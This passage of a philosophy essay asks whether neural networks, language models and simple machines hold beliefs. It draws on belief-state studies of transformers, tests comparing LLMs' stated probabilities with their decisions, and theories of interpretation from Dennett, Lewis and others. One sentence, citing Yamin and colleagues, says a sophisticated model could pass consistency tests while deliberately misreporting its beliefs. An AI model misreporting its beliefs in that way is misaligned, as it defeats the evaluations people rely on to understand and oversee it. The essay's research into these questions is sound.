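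A second source emitted two random digits and then a third that depended on whether the first two matched. Many of its 36 belief states give the same forecast for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched those between belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched those between next-symbol forecasts much less closely (0.31). So the network kept distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction.

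The systems were small, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues also acknowledged that they had found the right belief states but not how the network gets from one to the next, so they had not shown that it carries out Bayes' rule.

### Later sources, and an ordinary language model

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, repeated the test with recurrent networks as well as transformers, and with new data sources. One source would need infinitely many ordinary hidden states to generate its stream, but a single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, could generate it. Another has no finite description even in quantum terms, but a more general theory describes it in three dimensions. Although the networks ran on ordinary computers, their activity matched the compact description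 in each case, with an R² of 0.99 or more for the similarities between pairs of states. The activity of untrained networks matched these descriptions poorly.

This result complicates the word "belief", because for the two new sources the network tracks a summary of the past that determines the chances of every possible future, rather than a set of probabilities for ordinary hidden states. Even for simpler sources, infinitely many sets of hidden states could produce the same stream, and a network trained only on the stream cannot distinguish them. A network trained on the hillside sensor's readings might come to track whether the sprinkler was running, but only if sprinkler days and rainy days led to different readings later on. The objection that a machine only predicts its own inputs therefore still has some force against these networks.

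*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on data from five small processes running side by side. The network received each combination of their outputs as a single numbered symbol, one of 432. Each process had a three-dimensional hidden state. Tracking all the combinations jointly would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but tracking the processes separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's activity, and each process had its own nearly independent share of them. When random noise made separate tracking less accurate than joint tracking, the networks still began with about ten dimensions and added more later. All of these networks were small, and the data was artificial.

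In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave an existing language model, a small version of Llama 3.2, a list of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's forecast for the next one closely matched the curve. When the mean suddenly jumped from 300 to 700, the forecast soon centred on the new mean but became much wider, and it took about 300 more numbers to narrow again. We would expect roughly the same of someone who had noticed a change but was unsure of the new pattern.

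The internal states for different means lay along a curve, so a read-out that worked for means of 300 and 350 became less reliable further along. The standard test, which uses a single linear map, can therefore miss a distribution that is there. Sarfati and colleagues also changed the model's activity directly. Pushing it in a straight line from the states for 300 towards those for 700 moved the forecast to 500 but made it too wide. Pushing it along the curve moved the mean and kept the width about right. So these states affect the model's forecasts, which the 2024 experiments hadn't tested. The finding so far covers only lists of numbers.

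### Networks trained only on reward

Predicting a stream of symbols almost requires keeping track of its source. Animals learn from rewards, which are a narrower kind of feedback. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues trained recurrent networks on tasks that other researchers had given to mice. A drink came 1.2 to 2.8 seconds after a smell, but in one version no drink came on a tenth of trials. After two seconds without a drink in that version, it might still be coming or it might not, so the true state of the trial was hidden.

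The networks learned to estimate future reward, with later rewards counting for less. Their training signal was

error = reward now + γ × next estimate − present estimate,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. This extends Rescorla and Wagner's rule to rewards that arrive later. The training didn't mention hidden states or probabilities. A linear read-out of the trained networks still accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in the correct belief states when the drink always came, and 67 per cent when it sometimes didn't. The networks' errors also resembled the activity of dopamine neurons in the mice.

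This fits Dretske's view, because reward has shaped inner states that carry information about a hidden fact. But Hennig and colleagues found that smaller networks estimated reward just as well, even though their inner states resembled belief states less. Some networks with random, untrained connections could also support good estimates. An animal's success at predicting reward is therefore poor evidence that it has a belief state.

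### One number behind sixteen answers

A different approach leaves the inside of the network alone. If a doctor thinks a patient is probably ill, this one opinion should affect what she says, which tests she orders and what she would bet. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for the same unity in nine language models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

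- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease
- whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher average result

For each case, the researchers asked for 16 outputs, each in a separate request. Three were probability judgments, one given as a number and the other two as a choice among five options. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these came in three framings that should lead to the same choices. For example, a model might be told to say yes if the probability is at least one third, told that missing a true case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points if the answer is yes and loses one if it is no.

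Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 outputs for a case. For each yes-or-no decision j, their equation is

log-odds of saying yes = αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds of z,

where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). The numbers αⱼ and βⱼ belong to the question and stay the same from case to case. Since βⱼ must be positive, a higher z always makes yes more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when the log-odds of z is −αⱼ / βⱼ. For the numerical probability, they assumed that the model's reports scatter around z itself.

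Suppose a model should recommend an umbrella if the chance of rain is at least one third. With a β of 4, it would recommend one 94 per cent of the time when z is 0.5 and 6 per cent of the time when z is 0.2. With a β of 0.5, it would do so 59 and 41 per cent of the time. The model with the lower β would still recommend an umbrella more often when z is higher, but its z would do little to predict any single choice.

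Smolin and Wilder tested the equation on cases they hadn't used to fit it. They estimated z from the three probability judgments alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. The strongest models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weak models scored much lower. Neither a second hidden number nor a more flexible equation improved the predictions. For the strongest models, the equation also worked on a framing or a domain not used to fit it. The model's own numerical probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

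Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision framed in other terms, although risk aversion could also explain this. The effect largely disappeared in the strongest model. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, but not on the scale of probabilities. This recalls Zynda's point that the same choices can fit more than one scale.

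I find the result impressive as evidence of unity, but a very simple program could produce the same unity. A calculator that computed a patient's risk from age and blood pressure, reported it, and compared it with any given threshold would score almost perfectly. The test also doesn't require z to be accurate. The result is more interesting for language models because nobody built them around a risk score, and because the same equation fits both kidneys and werewolves.

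### Whether the belief belongs to the model or the conversation

Goldstein and Levinstein suggested that each conversation with a language model might have its own beliefs, even though all conversations share the model's connection weights. Smolin and Wilder tested this with two of the models they studied, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in a domain, they had the model write five passages of reasoning, then drew five probability estimates from each passage. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which passage they were drawn from.

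Answers that followed one passage also predicted answers that followed another, usually with better-than-chance accuracy, so the conversations had something in common. Predictions within a single passage were generally better, and sometimes much better.

People also reach different conclusions on different days, but a person who thinks about a patient twice normally remembers the first attempt. The model wrote each of the five passages without access to the others. It seems reasonable to attribute whatever all the conversations share, such as general opinions about kidney disease, to the weights, and the judgment about this patient to the individual conversation. Even that judgment is unstable, since the other half of the variation remained among estimates that followed the same reasoning.

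### Evidence of inconsistency

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, put a harder question to four versions of older language models: does the probability that a model states contain everything about the patient that influences its decision? Suppose a model gives two patients the same 30 per cent chance of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease in only one of them. If patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than others with the same stated probability, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. In symbols, a stated probability p is sufficient if

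P(ill given p and the decision) = P(ill given p).

Yamin and colleagues tried this on four medical tasks, and sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and task. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and about 5 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

A weaker requirement is that decisions should shift towards those that suit illness as the stated probability of illness rises. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations. In 6 others, the results were compatible with no change between some levels of probability, and in the remaining one the decisions shifted in the wrong direction.

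They also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. After a dark sky, for example, the chance of rain must equal the chance of wind followed by rain plus the chance of calm followed by rain. The language models usually broke this rule by more than a simple statistical program did. Models that did well on decisions didn't always do well on this test. Smolin and Wilder cite Chen and colleagues' *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026) among work arguing that models' stated probabilities break the probability axioms.

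These findings conflict less than they seem to. Bryan Wilder worked on both projects. The later one included stronger models and estimates z from many answers, so it can succeed where a single stated probability is incomplete. Breaking the axioms doesn't rule out belief, since people also break them when they answer the question about Linda the bank teller. Passing such tests is limited evidence too, because, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass them while deliberately misreporting what it believes.

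### Four criteria for a belief-like state

We can compare these studies using the conditions that Friedman and Duede criticized. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, call them accuracy, coherence, uniformity (across subjects) and use (in producing the output). All four are matters of degree in their account. Accuracy counts only on questions whose answers we would expect the model to know. Coherence requires, among other things, that the representation cover combinations such as "p and q" and stay the same when someone rewords the sentence.

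No single criterion is enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined a probe that other researchers had trained to detect what a model took to be true. The probe was right more than 80 per cent of the time on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added sentences containing "not". It had been detecting something other than truth that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

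My own reading of how the studies do is as follows:

| Study | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shai and colleagues (2024) | Yes | Roughly, since the read-out is close to a distribution | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hennig and colleagues | Partly | Not tested | Not tested | Not shown |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Yes | Not tested | Only if the read-out follows the curve | Yes |
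| Smolin and Wilder | Not required | Across framings, in strong models | Across domains, in strong models | Yes, in strong models |
| Yamin and colleagues | Not required | Poor | Varies with the task | Partly |

The last two rows describe answers, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein were concerned with inner states. They doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in a language model from behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken that doubt, at least for single yes-or-no questions.

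No row meets all four criteria. Researchers could come closer by looking inside a strong model for a state that matches z, changing it, and checking whether all 16 answers change together. If they did, the state would guide the model's decisions much as a doctor's opinion guides her decisions.

### What a general agent's choices reveal

All of these tests examine particular systems. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about every agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals: one can recover the probabilities that govern the agent's environment just by giving it goals and watching what it does.

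Suppose a robot's arm can push a stuck hatch, and each push works with probability 0.75. The robot will make 100 pushes, but first it must choose a goal by pressing one of two buttons. The left button sets the goal of at most k successes, and the right button sets the goal of more than k. A robot that always chose the more likely goal would press the right button for every k up to 74 and the left button from 75 onwards. From the point where it switches, we can infer that a push works about three times in four, without asking the robot for the probability.

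More generally, let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. Let n be the greatest number of steps in the agent's goals, and suppose its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then an observer can estimate P with an error no greater than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.75 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.06 when δ = 0 and about 0.09 when δ = 0.5. So even an agent that often fails must make choices that accurately reflect its environment, provided it can pursue long enough goals.

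The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can reach any state from any other, that the probabilities never change, that the agent observes everything, and that it doesn't choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions, although its proof requires δ to be below one half for agents that choose at random. Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because even perfect choices by such agents put no useful limit on the probabilities. The hillside machine is not a general agent, because it has only one fixed response to each morning.

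Unlike the representation theorems discussed earlier, this one assumes that the agent is competent, not that its preferences are consistent. It therefore recovers probabilities close to the true ones. This is a drawback for a theory of belief, because an agent with badly false expectations about its environment would fail too often for the theorem to apply. The agent also "contains" a model only in the sense that its choices determine the model. A vast table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would, and Block's objection to his conversation machine would apply equally to that table.

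### What is left for the symbolic view

Someone who agrees with Fodor can accept all of these results. The small prediction networks hold something like a weighted set of live possibilities, which is close to Stalnaker's account of belief but well short of an inner sentence. Fodor's defenders could say that a believer might use this information, but that nothing in these networks takes it to be true.

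Those who think belief requires symbols could argue that the networks carry out a symbolic program that the linear maps don't reveal. The geometry counts somewhat against this. Nearby points in a network's activity stand for similar expectations, but symbols don't normally work like that, since "rain" and "ruin" look similar but don't have similar meanings. Still, a linear map shows only one of the things that a network's activity encodes, and there could be discrete structure elsewhere.

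The network that tracked five processes separately comes closest to having parts that can vary independently. But those parts aren't combined into a structure that gives each one a role, as "Louise called Abdel" gives Louise the role of caller. Researchers could test for something nearer to systematicity by leaving certain combinations of the five processes out of training and checking whether the network tracks them correctly when they first occur.

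Language models are a harder case for both sides, because they work with words. Smolin and Wilder told each model to write out its reasoning before answering. A strong model could have written down a probability and then compared it with the threshold, so some of the unity behind the 16 answers may have come from sentences the model wrote. Repeating the experiment without written reasoning would show how much of the unity remains. If most of it did, a defender of symbols would have to find them inside the network. Nobody has yet shown that the number z, if it exists there, is part of anything like a sentence.

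## How much charity the ascription of belief requires

Smolin and Wilder could infer a hidden number from a language model's decisions partly because they had told the model how bad each mistake would be. Interpreters rarely have that information. Someone who sees a walker take an umbrella on some days but not others doesn't know how likely the walker thinks rain is or how much the walker minds getting wet.

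### The trade-off between belief and desire

The walker in the earlier example rated carrying an umbrella at a cost of 1 and getting wet at 3. Imagine a second walker who minds getting wet twice as much but thinks rain half as likely:

| What the walkers know | First walker's belief in rain | Second walker's belief in rain | Expected cost of no umbrella, for both | Choice of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
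| Nothing about today | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.90 | Leave it |
| The sky is dark | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.50 | Carry it |
| The sky is dark and there is wind | 0.75 | 0.375 | 2.25 | Carry it |

The second walker's beliefs are perfectly coherent. They follow from a distribution that gives dark-wind-rain 0.15, dark-wind-sun 0.25, dark-calm-sun 0.20 and light-calm-sun 0.40.

Ramsey's gambles would seem to distinguish the two walkers, but only if each prize is worth the same whether or not it rains. Suppose that, on a dark, windy day, the second walker values every prize at 2 times its usual worth if it rains and 0.4 times if it doesn't. Since 0.375 × 2 = 0.75 and 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.25, the second walker will choose the same gambles as the first.

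McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a more general result. They interpret a system by ascribing to it a goal and a belief about its environment. For any system that doesn't act at random, some combination of the two makes its actual behaviour the only rational behaviour. For example, the system could believe it is in an environment where success becomes impossible as soon as it does anything other than what it in fact does. A hatch that closes on dark, windy days is ideally rational if it has such a belief. McGregor and colleagues doubt that this kind of ascription would ever be useful, but their framework doesn't yet rank one ascription above another.

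Even an observer who knows an agent's goal can misjudge its beliefs. In another of their examples, an agent needs to succeed only once. Its first step has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, which would put it in situation X. If the step fails, the agent is in situation Y. The agent can't tell whether the step succeeded. Action A works in X and action B works in Y. The agent should choose B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. An observer who saw only that choice might conclude that the agent believed it was in Y, though the agent should think that only 10 per cent likely.

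### Charity, humanity and rationality

Interpreters get round this problem by making an assumption about the believer. In the late 1950s, the philosopher Neil Wilson named one such assumption the principle of charity. Suppose a man says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, died on the Ides of March and married Boadicea. Three of these statements are true if "Caesar" refers to Julius Caesar, but only one is true if it refers to Boadicea's actual husband. According to *A New Approach to Charity*, Wilson's rule was to choose the referent that makes the most statements true. By that rule, the man is talking about Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage. W. V. Quine then adopted charity for translating the language of an unfamiliar people, according to the same paper.

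Davidson applied charity to a person's beliefs as a whole. He thought an interpreter has to find them mostly true and consistent, and that nobody could begin to interpret a stranger without assuming this. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) quotes his summary that we understand others best when we interpret them "in a way that optimizes agreement". Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, treats Davidson's principle as significantly different from Wilson's.

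In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed a principle of humanity as an alternative to the principle of charity. An interpreter should ascribe the beliefs that he or she would have in the other person's circumstances, whether or not they are true. The two principles can support different ascriptions when circumstances are misleading. If a sprinkler out of sight is spraying someone's window, we can say under the principle of humanity that she believes it is raining, since we would believe it too. An interpreter who only wanted to maximize the truth of her beliefs would say that she believes there is water on the glass.

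In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) proposes ascribing to a system the beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. These are mainly the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, which usually starts from true beliefs. For example, someone who mistakenly believes that there is a snake on a barstool may correctly believe that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. The interpreter starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the standard where the evidence requires it.

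Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, lists six principles for getting from the physical facts about the imaginary Karl to what he believes, desires and means. Four concern Karl's language:

- Karl and his usual partners in conversation try to speak truthfully.
- The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite set of rules.
- What he says normally shows what he believes.
- His beliefs are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

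Lewis's principles of charity and rationalization would apply to a creature without words. His principle of charity is close to Grandy's principle of humanity. Roughly, it requires that the same method of learning would lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from the evidence of Karl, the person being interpreted, to his beliefs, and that the same basic values underlie our desires and his. The rationalization principle requires that Karl do whichever of the things he could do has the highest expected value, given his own beliefs and desires.

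Together these two principles can tell the walkers apart. If a walker has seen rain on 30 days in 100, our own way of learning would lead to a degree of belief of about 0.30, not 0.15. Rationalization then requires that a walker who leaves the umbrella at 0.30 and carries it at 0.50 rate getting wet at between 2 and about 3.3. But a real optimist, who believed in rain only to degree 0.15, would look like someone who doesn't much mind getting wet. Lewis allows for some of this by requiring only an approximate match between Karl's way of learning and ours.

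Lewis doubted that two different interpretations could satisfy all the right principles perfectly. If someone proved that two interpretations satisfied every principle found so far, he would conclude that some principles were still missing. This shows his confidence but does little to justify it.

### A memory that makes no statements

The hillside memory produces no statements, so Lewis's four principles about language don't apply to it. His approach can still apply, because his preferred method begins with charity and rationalization and treats speech as just one more kind of behaviour. Davidson would not have ascribed beliefs to something without a language, but we can use his principle of charity without accepting that restriction.

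Suppose we treat the machine's recall of rain as a statement and look for the content that makes it true most often. The machine recalls rain on the 40 dark, windy days in its records. In the last column, we assume, as before, that a sprinkler caused 25 of the 30 rain readings.

| Possible content of the recall | Days true, without a sprinkler | Days true, with a sprinkler |
|---|---|---|
| It is dark and windy | 40 | 40 |
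| The sensor will register rain | 30 | 30 |
| The tools are about to get wet | 30 | 30 |
| It will rain | 30 | 5 |

Under Wilson's rule, we would choose the first row, so the machine would have no expectation about the afternoon. Davidson's demand for consistency doesn't help much, because the machine has few states that could conflict.

The principle of humanity avoids this result but may ascribe too many beliefs. On a light, calm morning, a person with the machine's records would believe that it won't rain, but the machine has no state for the absence of rain. We could include this limitation in "its circumstances", but it is hard to know what we would believe if we could think of almost nothing.

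Dennett's rule depends on the machine's interests. A memory connected to nothing has no obvious interests, so the rule gives us no beliefs to ascribe to it. If the memory controls a hatch that keeps tools dry, the danger to the tools is relevant, but the overall ratio of sunny to rainy days isn't. The rule can also explain a false forecast of rain in the way Dennett requires, because the morning really was dark and windy, and most such days in the records ended with a rain reading.

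On Lewis's version of charity, ascribing beliefs to the machine depends on whether it learns roughly as we do. After 40 dark, windy days, it expects what we would expect. But a single day would be enough for it to expect sun after a light sky, when we would still be unsure. Its expectations therefore match ours better when it has plenty of evidence.

### Why a preference for simplicity isn't enough

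An interpreter who looks for the simplest explanation of the behaviour still needs charity, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

The hatch, which closes whenever rain is more likely than not, already illustrates the problem. Suppose closing it is equally inconvenient whether or not it rains. If wet tools are 3 times as bad as that inconvenience, the hatch should close at any probability of rain above one third, so the machine decides badly. If wet tools are twice as bad, one half is the right threshold and the machine decides perfectly. The machine's behavior is consistent with both descriptions.

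In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a policy π is a rule that gives an agent's action in every situation. A reward function R represents what the agent wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the agent's biases and false beliefs. The observer knows π completely and looks for a pair that satisfies

p(R) = π.

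Many absurd pairs satisfy this equation:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π whatever the reward.
- The agent wants only to do exactly what it does, with a reward of 1 for each action in π and 0 for any other, and its planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- The agent wants to avoid everything it does, and its planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

We can also take any sensible pairing of a desire with a way of acting on it and reverse both parts. Instead of wanting dry tools and acting sensibly, the machine then wants wet tools and always does what serves that desire worst, which results in the same behavior.

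To bring in simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The proof then goes as follows:

1. A few extra lines of code turn any pair that fits the behaviour into the policy, since they only have to apply the planner to the reward function. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines also turn the policy into any of the three absurd pairs, so these are not much more complex than the policy.
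3. The absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. Reversing a pair takes only a few lines, so a sensible pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer was the single character 0. Simplicity still fails if we count a program's running time as well as its length.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones because it has to contain a lot of information about human error. For example, people who have just thought of the last digits of their social security number offer more for goods if the digits are high, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible pair has to represent this effect as a mistake and specify its size, whereas the absurd pairs just reproduce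 the behaviour.

Ruling out the absurd pairs requires extra premises, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share some of these assumptions. Lewis's two principles are examples. Another is that people act rationally apart from random slips, which rules out the reversed pair but treats a systematic bias as a preference. Smolin and Wilder built a measurable kind of charity into their equation by requiring that a higher z always make a "yes" answer more likely. They could then check how well the equation predicted new answers.

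Looking inside the system may help, but it also requires assumptions. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong hand at poker, and Bob can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards. Alice stays in the game. She may want Bob's money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident manner that he holds the winning pair. Her choice is the same in both cases, although her desires and expectations are opposite. If Alice were a program, its code might show whether it had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this would help only if variables with names like "cards" meant what their names suggested. Fodor and Pylyshyn gave a similar warning about labels on nodes.

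### McCarthy's thermostat

Charity can also seem to make belief too easy to ascribe. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) argued, partly to provoke, that even a simple thermostat has beliefs. His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. McCarthy ascribes to it only three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He does not ascribe to it any belief about whether the heat is on.

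Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes the philosopher John Searle, who called this his favourite exaggerated claim on behalf of the digital computer.

McCarthy thought the beliefs we ascribe to a system should be fairly consistent, include the obvious consequences of one another, change sensibly with new information, and lead to actions that serve the system's goals. Between two ascriptions that explain the behaviour equally well, he preferred the one with fewer beliefs, so he would ascribe none to a stone. He didn't require the system to contain sentences, and wrote that the structure of "The room is too cold" belongs to "our language, not its". He conceded that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat has only modest benefit, because engineers can understand it perfectly well without doing so.

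*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) reports the philosopher William Child's distinction between pure and supplemented interpretationism. According to pure interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs if an interpreter can suitably interpret it as having them. This risks counting thermostats, and perhaps even thermometers, as believers. Supplemented interpretationism adds a further condition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat Dennett's reply to the problem as such a condition. He requires that ascribing beliefs to the system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does.

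In Dennett's example, we could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern does stay put, but we already knew it would and chose the belief and desire to fit.

### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's condition into a calculation. An object moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. An observer compares two kinds of description:

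- As a device, the object follows a table that gives its next move from its last move and what is in front of it. There are 4 × 6 = 24 such combinations, and the object may sometimes depart from the table.
- As an agent, it is trying to reach one of the balloons, and usually makes one of the best moves.

The observer starts with equal confidence in the two and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent given path) = P(path if agent) / [P(path if agent) + P(path if device)].

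The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower number means a better description.

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

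For the path to the magenta balloon, the odds favour an agent by more than 900 to 1. A simple rule describes the object that turns at walls much better than the claim that it wants to avoid them. The object that wasted 30 steps still counts as an agent, because the blue balloon was hard to reach. For random movement, the probability of a device is 0.92, although neither description fits well.

These results depend on which descriptions the observer considers, and those did not include the goal of running in circles. If the observer allowed goals as peculiar as those McGregor and colleagues construct, any fixed behaviour could count as an agent's. The observer therefore has to give peculiar goals less weight, which is another assumption.

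We can try the same comparison on the hillside machine. Its records contain three kinds of day, as they appear at noon: dark and windy, dark and calm, light and calm. As a device, a hatch could respond to these in 2³ = 8 ways, so each has a probability of 1/8. As an agent, the machine expects either rain or sun on each kind of day, which gives 8 possibilities, and aims to close the hatch either for rain or for sun, which gives 2. Of these 16 combinations, two fit what it does:

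- It expects rain only on dark, windy days, and closes the hatch for rain.
- It expects sun only on dark, windy days, and closes the hatch for sun.

The behaviour therefore has probability 2/16, or 1/8, and the comparison is an exact tie. Orseau and colleagues also treat the thermostat as borderline, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple.

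Suppose the memory now controls six things, all of which respond to the same recall. If the machine is treated as a device, it could behave in 8⁶ = 262,144 ways. If it is treated as an agent, it could have 8 × 2⁶ = 512 combinations of expectations and aims. Two of these fit its behaviour, which therefore has a probability of 1/256. The odds are now 1,024 to 1 in favour of an agent.

Two opposite interpretations still fit, and because they predict the same actions, predictive success cannot separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair has the same structure. Charity lets us choose between the two, because a machine that had registered rain on 30 of 40 dark, windy days and therefore expected sun would be learning backwards. Predictive success can give us a reason to think that a single expectation lies behind the six actions, but we need charity to conclude that it is an expectation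 of rain.

One might object that whether something has beliefs shouldn't depend on how good an observer is at physics. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked Dennett to imagine Martians who could predict every human movement from the motion of particles. Dennett replied that the Martians would still miss something objective. People can order 500 shares in a company with countless different movements of fingers and vocal cords, all with much the same effect on the market. The Martians would predict each order without seeing what the orders had in common.

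### Morgan's canon

The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a stricter rule for animals in 1894. Researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if they can explain it by a lower one. Under this rule, known as Morgan's canon, they should assume that a dog that lifts a gate latch with its head learned to do so by trial and error, unless there is evidence that it understands latches. Morgan later added that the canon allows the higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

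The canon is in tension with the principle of humanity, which encourages interpreters to put themselves in the animal's place. It also differs from McCarthy's preference for fewer beliefs, because a lower explanation may be more complicated than a higher one. For example, the associative explanation of how the chimpanzees in Uganda responded to misleading evidence needs several convenient assumptions about their past, but the canon still favours it, at least until someone shows those assumptions are false.

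In the calculation above, we can treat the canon as a starting bias towards devices. An observer who at first thought a device 1,000 times as likely as an agent would end up almost undecided about the machine with six actions. One who started with equal odds would be nearly certain that it was an agent. A strong bias makes sense where people have often been too generous, as they have with clever pets, but it can't be absolute. All animal behaviour has some physical explanation, so a rule that always preferred the lowest level would deny beliefs to humans as well. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a related reason for explaining animals' behaviour by their beliefs, which is that such explanations group together behaviours that a chemical explanation would treat as unrelated.

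### Room for error

An interpretation is also too generous if it makes a system right about everything. If we take the machine's recall of rain to mean only that it is dark and windy, the machine is wrong only when a sensor fails. Chalmers suggests treating the possibility of error as a test that any theory of content should pass, not as a rule for working out what a state represents. For our purposes, an interpreter should be able to say when the belief would be false, and give a reason for calling it false instead of reinterpreting it to make it true.

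When it was too hot upstairs in his home, McCarthy wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat was mistaken about the temperature of the water. Neither was mistaken, because the problem was a stuck valve. Still, it made sense to look for a mistaken thermostat, because each had the job of responding to a particular temperature. Without that job, a thermostat that switched on in a hot room would not be making a mistake.

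If the hillside machine's job is to protect the tools, its recall of rain can be false in the same modest way. But we can't yet tell from this whether, on a dry afternoon, it was wrong about the rain, the tools or its own next reading.

### Rain or only a wet reading

If the memory were connected to a railway crossing instead, so that its three sensors' signals came from a lamp, a bell and the track, its counts could be exactly the same, but the machine would "expect a train" rather than "expect rain". Dennett makes the same point about the thermostat, whose control mechanism could also regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Alone, the mechanism believes at most that something is too F, where F is unspecified. Likewise, the hillside memory alone supplies only the content that one kind of signal will follow two others, so an interpreter who says the machine believes it will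 rain has to supply the rest of the content.

Which belief we ascribe under the principle of humanity depends on what we count as the machine's place. A person standing on the hillside would expect rain, but a person who had spent a hundred days in a sealed room watching unlabelled lamps driven by the sensors would expect a certain lamp to light. The machine's evidence is closer to that of the person in the room.

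To interpret the machine as representing anything beyond its sensor readings, the interpreter has to give it a purpose outside its sensors. Suppose the owner puts a small roof over the rain sensor but leaves the tools exposed. The machine will gradually learn to recall sun on dark, windy days and leave the hatch open. It has learned something true if it was only ever predicting its readings, but it has been misled if its job is to keep the tools dry. Dennett's rule favours the second description, because rain rusts the tools whatever the sensor reads.

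Given this purpose, we can ascribe to the machine the belief that the tools are about to get wet, which is also true when the sprinkler is on. To ascribe a belief about rain, we need the machine to do something for which the difference between rain and sprinkler water matters. Suppose it also opens the lid of a water tank that the sprinkler can't reach. Closing the hatch helps whenever water would fall on the tools, but opening the lid helps only if it rains. If both actions follow the same recall, rain would make them both succeed. If the machine takes both actions on a day when only the sprinkler runs, the tank stays empty, and we have a reason to say that the machine was wrong.

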